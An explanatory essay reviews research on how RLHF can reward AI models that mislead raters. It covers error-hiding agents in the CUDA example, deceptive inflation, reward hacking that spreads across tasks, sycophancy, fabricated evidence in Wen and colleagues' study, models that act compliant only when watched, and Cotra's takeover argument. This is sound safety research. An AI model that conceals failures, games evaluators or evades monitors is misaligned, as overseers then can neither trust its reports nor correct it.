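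All three studies treat the gold standard as the truth, so they measure the gap between R_human and R_train but cannot reveal one between R* and R_human. If the gold model shared the raters' blind spot, a policy that exploited that blind spot would keep raising the gold score and would appear to be improving.

Better reward models may even make a blind spot more harmful. Aouad and colleagues recommend letting the KL divergence K grow with ln M, where M is the number of comparisons, because more data makes further optimisation safe as measured by the gold standard. For 300,000 comparisons, ln M is 12.6. In the worked example, moving from 1% to 99% manipulative answers takes a KL divergence of about 4.5. A developer who followed the rule could therefore optimise well past the point where the whole shift has happened, depending on how well comparisons on some prompts carry over to others.

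### Swapped choices and a misleading accuracy score

*Aligning to Illusions* (Wu, 2026) examined whether raters would notice if something went wrong with their labels, and whether routine tests of the reward model would detect it. The human experiment adapted earlier research on choice blindness, in which people chose between two faces and researchers secretly swapped the chosen face for the other. People noticed only 13% of the swaps at the time.

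Wu recruited 50 people online and gave each of them 20 pairs of AI responses to compare. After some choices, Wu displayed the selected response on a new page and asked for a written reason. Four times per person, the page showed the rejected response instead, labelled as the participant's choice. Participants noticed 18 of the 200 swaps, or 9%, and 39 of the 50 noticed none.

The written reasons suggest that several things were happening.

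| Reason given after a swap | Share of the 200 swaps |
|---|---|
| Objected that this was not the chosen response | 9.0% |
| Matched the response actually chosen | 34.5% |
| Matched the swapped response | 21.0% |
| Too vague to match either | 35.5% |

One participant had chosen a sensible explanation of why people call Lucifer the morning star. The page then displayed a response that described Lucifer as a planet and the brightest object in the night sky after the moon and the sun, and the participant praised this response as specific and accurate.

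Some people did notice the swaps. Many gave reasons that fitted their real choice, and nine who had not objected to any swap later described the manipulation in a questionnaire. They may have suspected a website error and carried on. Suspicion that raters keep to themselves does not protect training data, however, because rating platforms record only their choices.

The swaps came after participants had made their choices, and Wu does not suggest that rating platforms swap responses. The finding is more relevant to quality control, because a developer who asks raters to confirm or explain earlier choices may receive fluent explanations for wrong labels. The swaps may also have been harder to notice than they would be in ordinary rating work, because participants could no longer see the two responses side by side.

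AI judges had different weaknesses. Wu calmly told 15 language models that they had chosen the response they had rejected. Nine almost always objected, while the other six accepted the false claim in 4% to 33% of cases. Some models relied on rereading their own reasons to catch the false claim. When the first reply contained only a choice, DeepSeek-R1's acceptance rate rose from 1.5% to 51.7%. When Wu instead told models openly that the other response was much better, the median model gave way 91% of the time.

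Wu tested how wrong labels affect a reward model by randomly reversing some of the labels in Anthropic's HH-RLHF, a public dataset with about 160,000 training comparisons. Developers usually check a reward model by its pairwise accuracy, the share of held-out comparisons in which it gives the higher score to the response people preferred. Reversing 10% of the training labels lowered accuracy by only 0.9 percentage points, and reversing 30% lowered it by 4.5 points in the smaller of two reward models.

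The reward margin, the average lead of the preferred response, was much more sensitive. It halved when Wu had reversed about 16% of the labels for the smaller model and 33% for the larger. In the arithmetic at the start of this section, random flips cut the honest answer's lead from 1.39 to 0.75 points but left it ahead. Accuracy measures only which response is ahead, so it barely changes while the lead shrinks.

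Wu then used the damaged reward models to pick the best of up to 64 responses, and judged the picks with a reward model trained on the original labels. With half the labels reversed, the picks were no better than random, but the scores the damaged model gave them still rose as the number of responses increased. The reversed labels left no real preferences for the model to learn, and its scores tended to follow response length.

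Random reversals are the mildest form of corruption. When Wu reversed the 30% of comparisons with the smallest margins, the useful signal almost disappeared, whereas reversing the 30% with the largest margins left it mostly intact. A blind spot shared by raters would be even harder to detect. Accuracy fell in these experiments only because Wu tested every model on the original, unreversed labels. Developers usually draw their training and test comparisons from the same raters, so if those raters share a blind spot, a reward model that reproduces it scores as more accurate than one that resists it.

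Statistical tests detected even the 10% reversal when Wu compared several trained models with a clean reference. Developers rarely have such a reference, and raters with the same blind spot could not provide one.

### Whether training favours models that predict the rater

The optimal policy favours whichever answers raters score highest, whether honest or misleading. Ajeya Cotra (2022) argues in *Without specific countermeasures, the easiest path to transformative AI likely leads to AI takeover* that training capable models on human feedback will produce models that do this deliberately.

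Cotra imagines a company that trains one powerful model on a wide range of tasks, using human ratings and other measures of performance. The model learns to plan creatively and comes to understand its training and how its designers think. Because people make systematic errors, deceiving them sometimes earns a higher rating than honesty. A model that predicts its ratings can deceive raters only where they judge badly and be honest otherwise, so it outscores a model that is always honest. Cotra calls this strategy "playing the training game".

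Cotra argues that once many copies of the model are deployed and people can no longer follow what they do, the best way to get high rewards, or to achieve almost any other goal, may be to take control from humans. Cotra concludes that takeover is more likely than not if companies race to build the most powerful models they can, this kind of training scales to models able to advance science on their own, and companies take only basic precautions. Cotra assumes the racing and the basic precautions as a starting point for analysis and does not present them as predictions.

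A system can earn high ratings without a model of the rater, as the robot hand did. Habits such as agreeing with the user, writing at length and sounding sure might earn most of the reward that deception could add. Wang and colleagues note that such surface features are easier to produce than better reasoning, which suggests that models learn them first. These habits work well on a narrow range of tasks with predictable raters. As tasks become more varied and the blind spots differ from one to the next, a general ability to predict raters replaces a growing list of separate habits, and a model that already predicts people well has little more to learn to do this.

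Another objection is that reward strengthens whatever produced the rewarded behaviour, which need not be a desire for reward. A model could learn to mislead raters without wanting to control its future rewards. This weakens the argument that deception leads to takeover, but it doesn't show that models won't learn to deceive. Cotra replies that control would also benefit a model with other motives, because it brings security and resources. That reply applies only to models that pursue long-term goals, and a model that acts out of habit might not.

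Developers who catch a deceptive act can give it a very low reward. Cotra expects this to make the model more patient and careful, since the penalty falls only on attempts that people notice. Developers can also respond by improving what people are able to notice, as the white lines did for the robot hand. This removes the advantage of deception instead of teaching the model to hide it better. It matters most when raters see only part of the work, because training can then reward deceptive inflation, which means making results look better than they are.

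### Whether learned exploits spread to other tasks

Beigi, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking*, tested whether training a language model to exploit one weakness leads it to exploit others, using models of 7 to 8 billion parameters. Exploits should spread in this way if models learn something general about satisfying an evaluator rather than separate habits.

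Models were first trained in the ordinary way against a reward model. In Llama-2-7B, sycophancy, measured by how often the model abandoned a correct answer when a user disagreed, rose from 36.2% to 71.8%. The helpfulness score rose from 41.3 to 77.4. A KL penalty limited sycophancy to 57.6% but also limited the helpfulness score to 67.8.

In a separate experiment, a "Hacker" model was trained to find and exploit weaknesses in a fixed reward model. When it was trained only on code gaming, which includes writing the expected test results directly into a program, its rate of sycophancy rose from 36.2% to 58.7%. When it was trained only on sycophancy, its rate of code gaming rose from 4.2% to 28.3%.

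These effects are large, but the Hacker's training differed from ordinary RLHF in that its reward included a bonus for evading an "Auditor", a classifier that checked the reward model's internal activity for signs of exploitation. Training with that bonus may encourage a more general strategy than training on ratings alone. A less worrying possible explanation for the rise in sycophancy is that narrow training on code may have made the model less reliable on factual questions, and so quicker to give up a correct answer.

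The Auditor also served as a defence. When it reduced the reward for suspicious answers during ordinary training, sycophancy on Llama-2-7B ended at 39.1%, with almost no loss of helpfulness. An Auditor trained on sycophancy also reduced excessive length, and one trained on excessive length reduced sycophancy, but protection carried over less well to and from code gaming. Beigi and colleagues caution that errors in the preference data may need other remedies. The Auditor flags answers that earn high scores in ways that do not fit the raters' preferences, so it may miss answers that exploit the raters' own blind spot, because those answers do fit their preferences.

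MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic reported in *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (2025) that reward hacking led to broader misalignment. According to Beigi and colleagues, models that had learned to exploit rewards in one domain could progress to more strategic misconduct, such as appearing to comply when monitored while pursuing other objectives when unobserved. Golechha, Black and Bloom, at the UK AI Security Institute, followed up on the Anthropic study and also found some misalignment. A reader of their post pointed out that the rates were low on every test except Frame Colleague, and that the margins of error were fairly wide.

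That reader also raised a puzzle about inoculation prompting, a remedy in which the training prompt openly permits the exploit so that the model does not learn it as misconduct. In Golechha and colleagues' experiments, prompting the model to hack produced the highest average rate of misalignment, which appears to conflict with Anthropic's results. For blind spots in human judgment, the closest evidence is still the Hacker's move from sycophancy to code gaming, because a model can learn from human ratings to agree with people who are mistaken.

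## What an AI learns when raters see only part of its work

An AI agent that searches the web or runs commands on a computer does much of its work out of the rater's sight. People who ask ChatGPT to look something up online, for example, do not see the pages it reads, but they can still give its answer a thumbs-up.

*When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) works out mathematically what RLHF teaches a model when raters see only part of its work, a condition the paper calls partial observability. It assumes an otherwise reliable rater who has fixed goals, would value any outcome correctly after seeing all of it, and makes only random mistakes when choosing between two options.

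### From events to appearances

The main example is an agent that has to install drivers for an Nvidia graphics card and then CUDA, a programming toolkit that needs those drivers. The rater reads only a log of the output. The agent can discard error messages by adding a standard suffix to the CUDA installation command. The log then shows a message if the installation succeeds and nothing if it fails.

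A state sequence is everything that happens in one attempt, such as "drivers installed, CUDA failed, error hidden, end". Each state has a true reward, written R* in earlier sections, and these rewards add up to the sequence's true return, G. The observation is the log that the sequence produces. Different sequences can produce identical logs. If a log shows only the driver installation, the agent may have stopped there, or it may have hidden a failed CUDA installation.

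The rater's belief, B, assigns a probability to each sequence that could lie behind the log. The rater then values the log at the average true return of those sequences:

G_obs(z) = Σ B(z′ | O(z)) · G(z′)

Here z is the sequence that really happened, O(z) is the log it produced, and the sum runs over every sequence z′ that the rater considers possible. B can be arranged as a matrix with a row for each log and a column for each sequence. Lang and colleagues write the apparent returns of all the logs as B·G, the product of this matrix and the list of true returns, G.

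The rater chooses between two logs according to the Bradley-Terry formula, but with apparent returns in place of true ones. Standard RLHF treats each choice as a judgment of what really happened. With unlimited comparisons, the reward model therefore learns the apparent return, G_obs, up to a constant that does not affect training. Reinforcement learning then maximises J_obs, the average of G_obs over the sequences a policy produces, instead of J, the average of the true return G. A policy scores well on J_obs if it makes the rater believe that good outcomes happened, whether or not they did. The same problem affects DPO.

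### How much suspicion stops an agent from hiding errors

In the CUDA example, installing the drivers earns 1 point and installing CUDA earns 10. A failed CUDA installation loses 5 points if the failure is visible in the log and 5 + h if the agent hides it, where h is the rater's extra dislike of concealment.

Suppose the log mentions only the drivers. If the agent stopped there, the true return is 1. If it went on to hide a failure, the true return is 1 − (5 + h). Let s be the rater's suspicion, meaning the probability they give to a hidden failure. The log then has an apparent return of 1 − s(5 + h), while a log with a visible failure has a return of −4. Hiding errors pays as long as

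1 − s(5 + h) > −4, or s < 5/(5 + h)

With h = 1, the threshold is about 83%, so a rater who is 80% sure that the agent hid a failure will still reward hiding. A hidden failure is only one point worse than a visible one, and there is a 20% chance of a much better outcome. The threshold falls to 50% if h = 5 and to 20% if h = 20. It does not depend on how often the installation succeeds, because a success looks the same with or without the suffix.

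The table assumes h = 1 and an installation that succeeds half the time.

| Policy | True value, J | Apparent value, J_obs, at 50% suspicion | Apparent value, J_obs, at 90% suspicion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stop after the drivers | 1 | −2 | −4.4 |
| Try CUDA and log errors | 3.5 | 3.5 | 3.5 |
| Try CUDA and hide errors | 3 | 4.5 | 3.3 |

Training selects the policy that hides errors when the rater's suspicion is 50%, but selects the best policy, which logs them, when it is 90%. Lang and colleagues ran this training with a simulated rater, varying the suspicion and the penalty. The learned behaviour switched exactly where the formula predicts.

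The rater errs by holding a belief that does not match the policy. If an agent always tries CUDA and hides its errors, the rater should be certain that CUDA failed whenever the log mentions only the drivers. Lang and colleagues proved that J_obs equals J if the rater knows the policy exactly and reasons perfectly about it. But the logs do not show how often an agent hides failures, so someone would have to check what the agent actually did, and keep checking because training changes the policy.

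Making the rater more suspicious does not always help. If CUDA installs successfully less than a third of the time, the best policy is to stop after the drivers. Training never selects that policy if success is possible, because trying CUDA and hiding errors produces the same log as stopping when the install fails and a better one when it succeeds. The agent hides its errors when the rater's suspicion is below the threshold, and above it makes a visible attempt that will probably fail, to show that it is not hiding anything. With a 10% chance of success, 90% suspicion and h = 1, this visible attempt is worth −2.5. Stopping is worth 1, but the rater estimates its value at −4.4.

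### When distrust rewards unwanted reports

In another example, an agent installs Python and then NumPy, a Python package for numerical work. By default, the NumPy command logs only errors, so a successful installation looks the same to the rater as skipping NumPy. The agent can turn on verbose logging to show that the installation worked, but this fills the log with text the rater would rather not read.

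Python's reward is the same in every case, so we can leave it out. The paper's formulas then correspond to 5 points for NumPy, a loss of 1 for a failed installation, and a cost v for a verbose log after a success. Let t be the rater's trust, meaning the probability they give to a successful quiet installation when the log does not mention NumPy. Skipping NumPy then looks as if it is worth 5t. If the installation succeeds with probability p, verbose logging is worth p(5 − v) − (1 − p), or p(6 − v) − 1, and the rater values it correctly. Verbose logging wins if

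t < (p(6 − v) − 1)/5

With p = 0.5 and v = 1, the threshold is 30%.

| Policy | True value, J | Apparent value, J_obs, at 90% trust | Apparent value, J_obs, at 10% trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skip NumPy | 0 | 4.5 | 0.5 |
| Install it quietly | 2 | 1.75 | −0.25 |
| Install it with verbose logging | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 |

The agent learns to skip installing NumPy when the rater is trusting and to write long logs when the rater is distrustful. Installing NumPy quietly is the best policy, but the agent doesn't learn it at any level of trust, because to the rater it looks the same as skipping NumPy when the installation succeeds and worse when it fails.

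Lang and colleagues use a small counterexample to show that raters cannot, in general, fix this by choosing more cleverly. One action usually leads to an excellent result but occasionally to a poor one that looks different. Another always leads to a mediocre result that looks identical to the excellent one. If the rater prefers the shared appearance to the poor result, the mediocre action wins because it produces that appearance every time. If the rater prefers the poor result, a third action that always produces it wins. No consistent way of choosing between appearances makes the best action win.

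### Deceptive inflation and overjustification

Lang and colleagues describe these failures using two kinds of error. A sequence's overestimation error is the amount by which its apparent return exceeds its true return, and its underestimation error is the amount by which its true return exceeds its apparent return. Each error is zero if there is no such excess. A policy's errors are the averages of these errors over the sequences it produces.

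They then compare the trained policy with a reference policy, which in the theorem is truly optimal. A policy shows deceptive inflation if it has a higher average overestimation error than the reference and also a higher J_obs. It shows overjustification if it has a lower average underestimation error than the reference but also a lower J, meaning that it does worse work so that the rater underestimates it less.

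In Filan's podcast interview *RLHF Problems with Scott Emmons*, Emmons, one of the paper's core researchers, illustrates deceptive inflation and overjustification with a child whose parents have asked for a clean house. The child commits deceptive inflation by sweeping dirt under the furniture, and overjustification by carrying the broom through the living room on every trip so that the parents see it while trying to watch television.

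Theorem 4.5 applies when the same sequence always produces the same observation, the rater chooses as described above, and training finds a policy that maximises J_obs. Suppose this policy is not truly optimal, and some truly optimal policy does not maximise J_obs. Then, compared with that optimal policy, the trained policy must show deceptive inflation, overjustification or both.

The proof is short. A sequence cannot be both overestimated and underestimated, so its overestimation error minus its underestimation error is simply G_obs − G. Averaging over a policy's sequences gives

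average overestimation − average underestimation = J_obs − J

The trained policy has a higher J_obs and a lower J than the optimal policy, so J_obs − J is larger for the trained policy. This difference equals overestimation minus underestimation, so the trained policy must cause more overestimation, less underestimation or both. More overestimation together with a higher J_obs is called deceptive inflation, and less underestimation together with a lower J is called overjustification.

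The same reasoning shows that a worse policy can be rated at least as highly as a better one only if it gains at least as much from rating errors as it loses in true return. Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) state this condition as an inequality in *Mitigating Agentic Deception via Evaluation-Side Partially Observable Games*, where they train a monitor to expose what evaluators miss. At 50% suspicion, hiding CUDA errors loses half a point of true return and gains 1.5 points from overestimation.

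The theorem classifies the failures but does not establish how common or serious they are. Its categories can also be broader than their names suggest. In one of Lang and colleagues' examples, the best action looks the same to the rater as a disastrous one, so the agent learns to take a worse action that looks safe. This counts as overjustification because the rater underestimates that action less than the best one, even though the agent has made no extra effort to report anything. In another example, an agent that starts in a bad position by chance gives up a real reward to avoid revealing where it started.

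Neither definition requires intent, and Emmons says this was deliberate. Whether a policy counts as deceptive depends on the reference policy. Filan points out that the truly optimal policy might keep people unusually well informed as a by-product. A policy that informed them less could then count as deceptive, even if it did nothing that most people would call deception. Emmons replies that the team considered letting users of the definition choose their own reference policy, but decided that a poor choice could change the definition's meaning too much.

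Filan also questions whether overjustification is always bad. If developers are worried about what an agent is doing, information about its behavior may help them design the next agent, even if providing it lowers performance somewhat. This is a good reason to count the value of oversight as part of the true return. This reason does not apply to the NumPy example, where the true return already includes everything the rater cares about.

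If every answer is either right (worth 1) or wrong (worth 0) and the rater is always sure of their verdict, the average overestimation error is the share of all answers that are wrong but accepted. This equals the share of answers that are wrong multiplied by the false positive rate. Training can therefore increase this error by making more answers wrong or by making the wrong ones more convincing.

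### What ratings leave open when the rater's beliefs are known

A developer who knew the rater's beliefs could try to infer the true returns from the ratings, and this works in the NumPy example. Some logs have only one possible explanation, and their ratings together show that skipping NumPy is worth 0. A rater with 90% trust values a log that does not mention NumPy at 4.5. Since skipping NumPy adds nothing, 4.5 must be 90% of the value of a quiet installation, which is therefore worth 5. A rater with 10% trust values that log at 0.5, which gives the same answer.

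In the CUDA example, the true reward cannot be recovered from the ratings, because a successful installation produces the same log whether the agent was set to hide errors or to log them. Suppose the rater thinks the two settings are equally likely, and success is actually worth 10 points under either. If success were instead worth 110 points with errors hidden and −90 with errors logged, the average would still be 10 and every rating would be the same. A model trained on those second values would always choose to hide errors.

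Theorem 5.2 shows that a return function fits the ratings if and only if it equals the true return G plus a constant plus some function G′ that meets two conditions. B·G′ must be zero, so that G′ cancels out in the rater's averages, and G′ must be a possible sum of rewards for individual states. In symbols, G′ lies in ker B ∩ im Γ, where Γ is the matrix that adds up state rewards into returns. Lang and colleagues call this set the ambiguity. If it contains only zero, the ratings determine the true return up to a constant. Otherwise, more ratings cannot single out the true return, and some of the return functions that fit lead to even worse policies than maximising J_obs does.

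The NumPy case is solvable only because returns must be sums of state rewards. This lets the developer use the clear logs to work out the value of skipping NumPy.

Lang and colleagues tested the idea in four cases with a simulated rater. They trained one reward model in the ordinary way and another with the rater's beliefs built into its loss function, then calculated the best policy for each.

| Case | Ordinary RLHF | RLHF with known beliefs | Truly best policy |
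|---|---|---|---|
| CUDA, 50% success, 50% suspicion | Hides errors | Hides errors | Logs errors |
| CUDA, 10% success, 90% suspicion | Tries CUDA visibly | Stops after the drivers | Stops after the drivers |
| NumPy, 50% success, 90% trust | Skips NumPy | Installs it quietly | Installs it quietly |
| NumPy, 50% success, 10% trust | Uses verbose logging | Installs it quietly | Installs it quietly |

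Ordinary RLHF failed in all four cases. Accounting for the rater's beliefs gave the optimal policy in three of them, two with NumPy and one with CUDA. The theory explains only the two NumPy successes. Both CUDA cases are ambiguous, and Lang and colleagues attribute the CUDA success to luck.

They also proved that when there is no ambiguity, small errors in the assumed beliefs cause only small errors in the inferred returns. But a modest error can still change which policy scores highest. Suppose the rater in the NumPy example has 10% trust but the developer assumes 20%. The quiet installation then appears worth 2.5 instead of 5. A verbose installation is worth 4, so training returns to verbose logging.

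Nobody could write down B for a real task. The example worlds have only a handful of states, and the developer knows the rater's beliefs exactly. Real people do not assign probabilities to every possible history of a computer, so Lang and Forré (2025), in *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*, model beliefs about broader features of behaviour instead. Lang and colleagues also assume a single rater who is unaffected by moods or earlier comparisons, whereas real training pools ratings from many people with different beliefs.

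Some of these simplifications make RLHF look better than it is. The simulated rater averages over possibilities without bias, and its observations depend only on what happened, not on what the agent says about it. An agent that writes its own summary of its work has another way to influence the rater. The examples therefore show that RLHF can reward deception when even a nearly ideal rater sees only part of the agent's work, but they don't show how often this happens in real training.

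### Asking the AI what happened

A developer would not need to model the rater's beliefs if the AI could reliably report what the rater missed. *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021), a report from the Alignment Research Center, had already informally described the problem of getting an AI to do this. Latent knowledge here means facts that a model's internal workings reflect but its visible output does not.

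"Eliciting Latent Knowledge" describes an imaginary AI that protects a diamond in a high-security vault. The owner can watch the diamond on camera but cannot follow the complicated actions the vault's machinery can perform. The AI contains a predictor of what the camera will show if a proposed series of actions is carried out. The AI searches for actions whose predicted video looks good to people. Some of those actions keep the diamond safe, but others replace it with a fake or tamper with the camera, and the video looks just as good.

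To predict the video correctly after someone tampers with the camera, the predictor must take the tampering into account. Christiano, Cotra and Xu therefore consider adding a reporter, an extra part of the network that uses the predictor's internal calculations to answer questions such as "Is the diamond still in the room?" People can train the reporter on simple situations where they are sure of the answer, in the hope that it will keep answering correctly in situations they cannot follow.

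Two kinds of reporter would do well in this training. A direct translator converts the predictor's model of the world into human terms. If the predictor tracks what is at every point in space, for example, the translator finds the diamond's position and reports whether it is in the vault or in a robber's bag. A human simulator predicts what a person would conclude from the video and the list of actions, and gives that as its answer. If a thief takes the diamond and leaves a convincing picture of it in front of the camera, the direct translator's answer is that the diamond is gone, while the human simulator's is that it is safe.

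The training data cannot distinguish the direct translator from the human simulator, because it includes only situations that people judge correctly. In those situations, what a person would believe is true, so both reporters give the same answers and have the same training loss. Adding harder situations does not help, because people would label some of them wrongly. The human simulator would reproduce those wrong labels and score better than the direct translator. In the CUDA example, a human simulator would tell the rater only what they already suspected from the log.

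More cameras would help, as they would have with the robot hand. Christiano, Cotra and Xu recommend having many independent sensors but do not want to rely on them, because a capable enough planner might find a way to fool all of them. The researchers would rather not have a powerful system searching for such plans while people keep adding sensors to stop it.

*The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward and colleagues, 2026) turns this argument into theorems. In the paper, an AI is honest if it gives the answer it considers most probable, and robustly capable if it performs optimally however conditions change. If evaluators' mistakes during training follow a learnable pattern, every robustly capable AI will simulate the evaluator instead of being honest. Even if evaluators make no mistakes during training, the AI may learn to simulate them if they would make mistakes in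 some other situation.

The result for perfect feedback is weaker than the paper's title suggests. It shows that dishonesty is possible, not certain, and it applies only to training methods that do not favour one equally capable AI over another. Real training may favour some solutions. *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (Harris, Corra and colleagues, 2026) cites evidence that neural networks tend to learn simpler patterns first, and that strong models trained on a weaker model's labels correct only some of that model's errors. Whether honesty is the simpler pattern is unclear. The predictor has already inferred what happened, which favours translating that information honestly, but translation gets harder as the AI's picture of the world becomes less like a person's.

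Several proposals try to make training favour reporters that tell the truth over human simulators, which answer as a human watching the video would. The Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* describes one that uses pairs of situations with identical videos, where the diamond is safe in one and stolen in the other. A human simulator must give the same answer to both, so training could reward reporters whose answers differ. But a reporter that got both cases backwards would also be rewarded. The centre's *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK* describes a later approach, which tries to distinguish predictions that the diamond will really stay from predictions that it will only appear to stay.

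Other researchers look for the knowledge inside the model. According to *Attention Gathers, MLPs Compose* (2026), Mallen and colleagues trained "quirky" language models in 2023 to make systematic errors in certain contexts, such as when the name Bob appeared in the prompt. Linear probes, which are simple classifiers that read a model's internal activity, often recovered the correct answer from the middle layers even when the model's output was wrong. This is encouraging evidence that a model can keep correct information that does not appear in its output. However, the researchers had planted the errors and so knew the right answers, which developers would not know for a question that nobody can check.

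Harris and colleagues instead tried to change what the model learns in training. They added a label to each training prompt describing how easily the evaluator could be swayed, then used the trained model with a label describing an evaluator who could not be swayed. They tested this on a small language model that judged whether a user's answer to a one-digit addition problem was correct. Without labels, the model accepted wrong answers 47.9% of the time after training. With accurate labels, the average fell to 21.6%, but the results varied widely, and three of the nine training runs failed to overcome the model's original tendency to agree.

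The training signal in this experiment was also less misleading than a true blind spot would be. Accepting a wrong answer earned between 0.5 and 1.5 points, depending on the evaluator, and rejecting one always earned 1 point, so honesty earned more reward with the less suggestible evaluators. The model could learn from the labels how its reward changed with the evaluator and extend the pattern. Developers can write such labels only for weaknesses they already know about, and when all raters miss the same hidden failure, their ratings don't show that a label is needed.

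## Training on the judgments of paid raters

Lang and colleagues used a simulated rater, so their results leave open whether ordinary RLHF on real people's judgments teaches language models to mislead. To test this directly, researchers could train a model on ratings, then have people judge its answers from before and after training to questions whose correct answers the researchers know. If people approve more answers after training but the number of correct answers hasn't risen, the model has become more convincing without becoming more accurate. A 2024 study ran a test much like this and found a large effect, but a later re-examination of its code casts doubt on part of the result.

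### Raters sometimes prefer a convincing mistake

An earlier study, *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2023), examined whether the ratings themselves favor sycophancy. The researchers had GPT-4 compare 15,000 pairs of answers from Anthropic's HH-RLHF dataset on 23 features, such as truthfulness and assertiveness, then estimated how much each feature changed the chance that raters preferred an answer. Matching the user's beliefs was consistently among the strongest predictors. However, no single feature changed that chance by more than about six percentage points, and truthfulness also made an answer more likely to be preferred.

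They also collected 266 misconceptions and compared answers that corrected the user with answers that agreed as convincingly as possible. The reward model used to train Anthropic's Claude 2 preferred the agreeing answer 95% of the time when the correction gave no explanation, partly because it favored answers with explanations. It usually preferred corrections that explained the mistake, but on the hardest misconceptions it still chose the agreeing answer 45% of the time.

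Crowd-workers without internet access also tended to prefer the explained corrections, though less reliably as the misconceptions got harder. They were judging someone else's conversation.

Preferences like these do not show that training makes a model more sycophantic. When Sharma and colleagues used the Claude 2 reward model to pick the best of up to 32 answers, two of the three kinds of sycophancy they measured became less common. Some kinds, including repeating a user's mistake, increased during Claude 2's reinforcement learning, but the model was already sycophantic when that stage began.

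### Testing people before and after training

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, used two tasks with known answers. In the reading task, from the QuALITY dataset, a model receives a question about a text and two possible answers, picks one and argues for it. The texts, many of them stories, average about 5,000 tokens (words or parts of words). In the programming task, from the APPS dataset, a model writes a Python program. The program counts as correct if it passes all the dataset's tests for that problem, an average of 34.

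Both models were small, with about 7 billion parameters. Wen and colleagues trained them to imitate example answers and then applied reinforcement learning. For the reading task, they tried two reward models. They trained one on the verdicts of people who had judged arguments in earlier debate experiments on the same task, and the other on votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare two models' answers to their own prompts.

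The researchers had too few human ratings of programs to train a reward model, so they used a rule that rewarded any program that passed the problem's two easiest tests. The rule imitated evaluators in a pilot study, who wrote an average of 2.4 simple tests per program. Its results correlated with evaluators' judgments at 0.59, almost as closely as evaluators' judgments correlated with one another (0.63).

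Wen and colleagues then recruited 35 people for the reading task, many of them teachers, writers or editors, and ten students with Python experience for the programming task. The researchers excluded candidates who did badly in practice rounds or simply agreed with the model. The readers had the whole text but only three minutes, far too little to read it all. The programmers had ten minutes and could run each program on their own tests. Both groups earned more for correct verdicts, and none of the participants knew whether an output came from before or after the reinforcement learning.

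| Training reward | Rise in approval | Evaluators' error rate | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading: verdicts from earlier experiments | 6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Reading: Chatbot Arena votes | 9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programming: two easiest tests | 14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Correctness barely changed in any of the three cases. The false positive rates cover only questions that the model got wrong both before and after training, so a different mix of questions cannot explain the rise.

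In programming, practically all the extra approvals went to wrong programs, assuming correctness stayed the same. Let a be the share of all outputs that are wrong but approved, which Lang and colleagues would call the average overestimation error, and let b be the share that are right but rejected. The raters' error rate is a + b, and with correctness unchanged, the change in approval is the change in a minus the change in b. The error rate rose by 14.4 points and approval by 14.3, so a rose by about 14 points and b hardly changed.

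By the same calculation, *a* rose by about 8 points with the Chatbot Arena reward and 11 points with the reward based on earlier verdicts. With the latter, *b* also rose by about 5 points, so evaluators rejected more of the correct answers as well. Their final error rate was 58.5%, higher than the 50% expected from random guessing.

Evaluators put in no less effort after the model was trained. The programmers spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs (558 seconds against 540) and wrote slightly more tests. Between 71% and 90% of evaluators made more errors after training, depending on the reward, so the results were not driven by a few gullible people. However, the programming result comes from only ten people, and the rise in their error rates is only just statistically significant (p = 0.049).

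### How the trained models misled people

In the reading task, the models invented evidence both before and after reinforcement learning, but the later inventions were more convincing. On a question about open-access publishing, the trained model supported a wrong answer with made-up statistics, and an evaluator cited them as a reason for agreeing. The trained model also quoted real fragments of the text that seemed to support a wrong answer, and it argued consistently for one side, whereas the initial model sometimes switched sides partway through.

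In the programming task, wrong programs from the trained model could pass all three to five tests that an evaluator wrote, while those from the initial model typically failed the first. In one case, the trained model's program passed every test the evaluator tried but only 26.8% of the tests in the dataset. The initial model's program passed 58.3% of the dataset's tests, but its clear structure made the error easy for evaluators to find. The trained model tended to write more tangled code with fewer helper functions, so evaluators had to rely on their tests instead of following the logic.

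As a control, Wen and colleagues trained models on the true reward, which depended only on correctness. These models got more answers right and misled people far less often when they were wrong, which suggests that the flawed rewards caused the effect.

Wen and colleagues also tried to detect the misleading outputs by probing the model's internal activity. A similar probe had scored 99.3%, where 50% is chance, on a "sleeper agent", a model that other researchers had deliberately trained to write flawed programs whenever a trigger appeared in the prompt. On Wen and colleagues' model, the probe did little better than chance, even after they improved the method.

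One possible reason is that a sleeper agent's flaws follow a rule it has learned, and a probe can detect that rule. A small model that makes an ordinary programming mistake may have no internal record that the program is wrong, so a probe would have nothing to find. More capable models sometimes identify an answer as wrong. *Benevolent Schemers and Where to Find Them* (N8 Programs, 2026) describes a training episode in which Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 identified the published answer as incorrect but predicted that the answer key would probably still reward that answer.

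### What the models could not see

In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll examined the study's code and found two serious problems with the reading task.

The reward model received the question, the two answers and the trained model's argument, but not the story, so it could score an answer only by how plausible the argument sounded. If someone rewrote the story to make the other answer correct, every reward would stay the same, as in the mirror world of Everitt and colleagues' proof.

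The other is that the model being trained was given only the beginning of each story. The code cut stories off after 482 tokens, about a tenth of their average length. Chandna and colleagues used GPT-4o to check whether the shortened stories still contained enough information to answer the question. It classified 88.6% of those in the training set and 86.4% of those in the validation set as not containing enough.

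A model in this position has little chance of learning to answer correctly. The model's accuracy stayed at about 50%, no better than guessing, so it could earn more reward only by arguing better. When Chandna and colleagues repeated the original training, their models gave the same letter, either A or B, about 98% of the time.

The programming task had milder versions of the problem. The experiment's code cut off roughly a third of the problem descriptions and limited each program to 384 tokens, which may have favoured dense, unreadable code. Chandna and colleagues write that they would be somewhat surprised if these limits explained most of the effect on programming.

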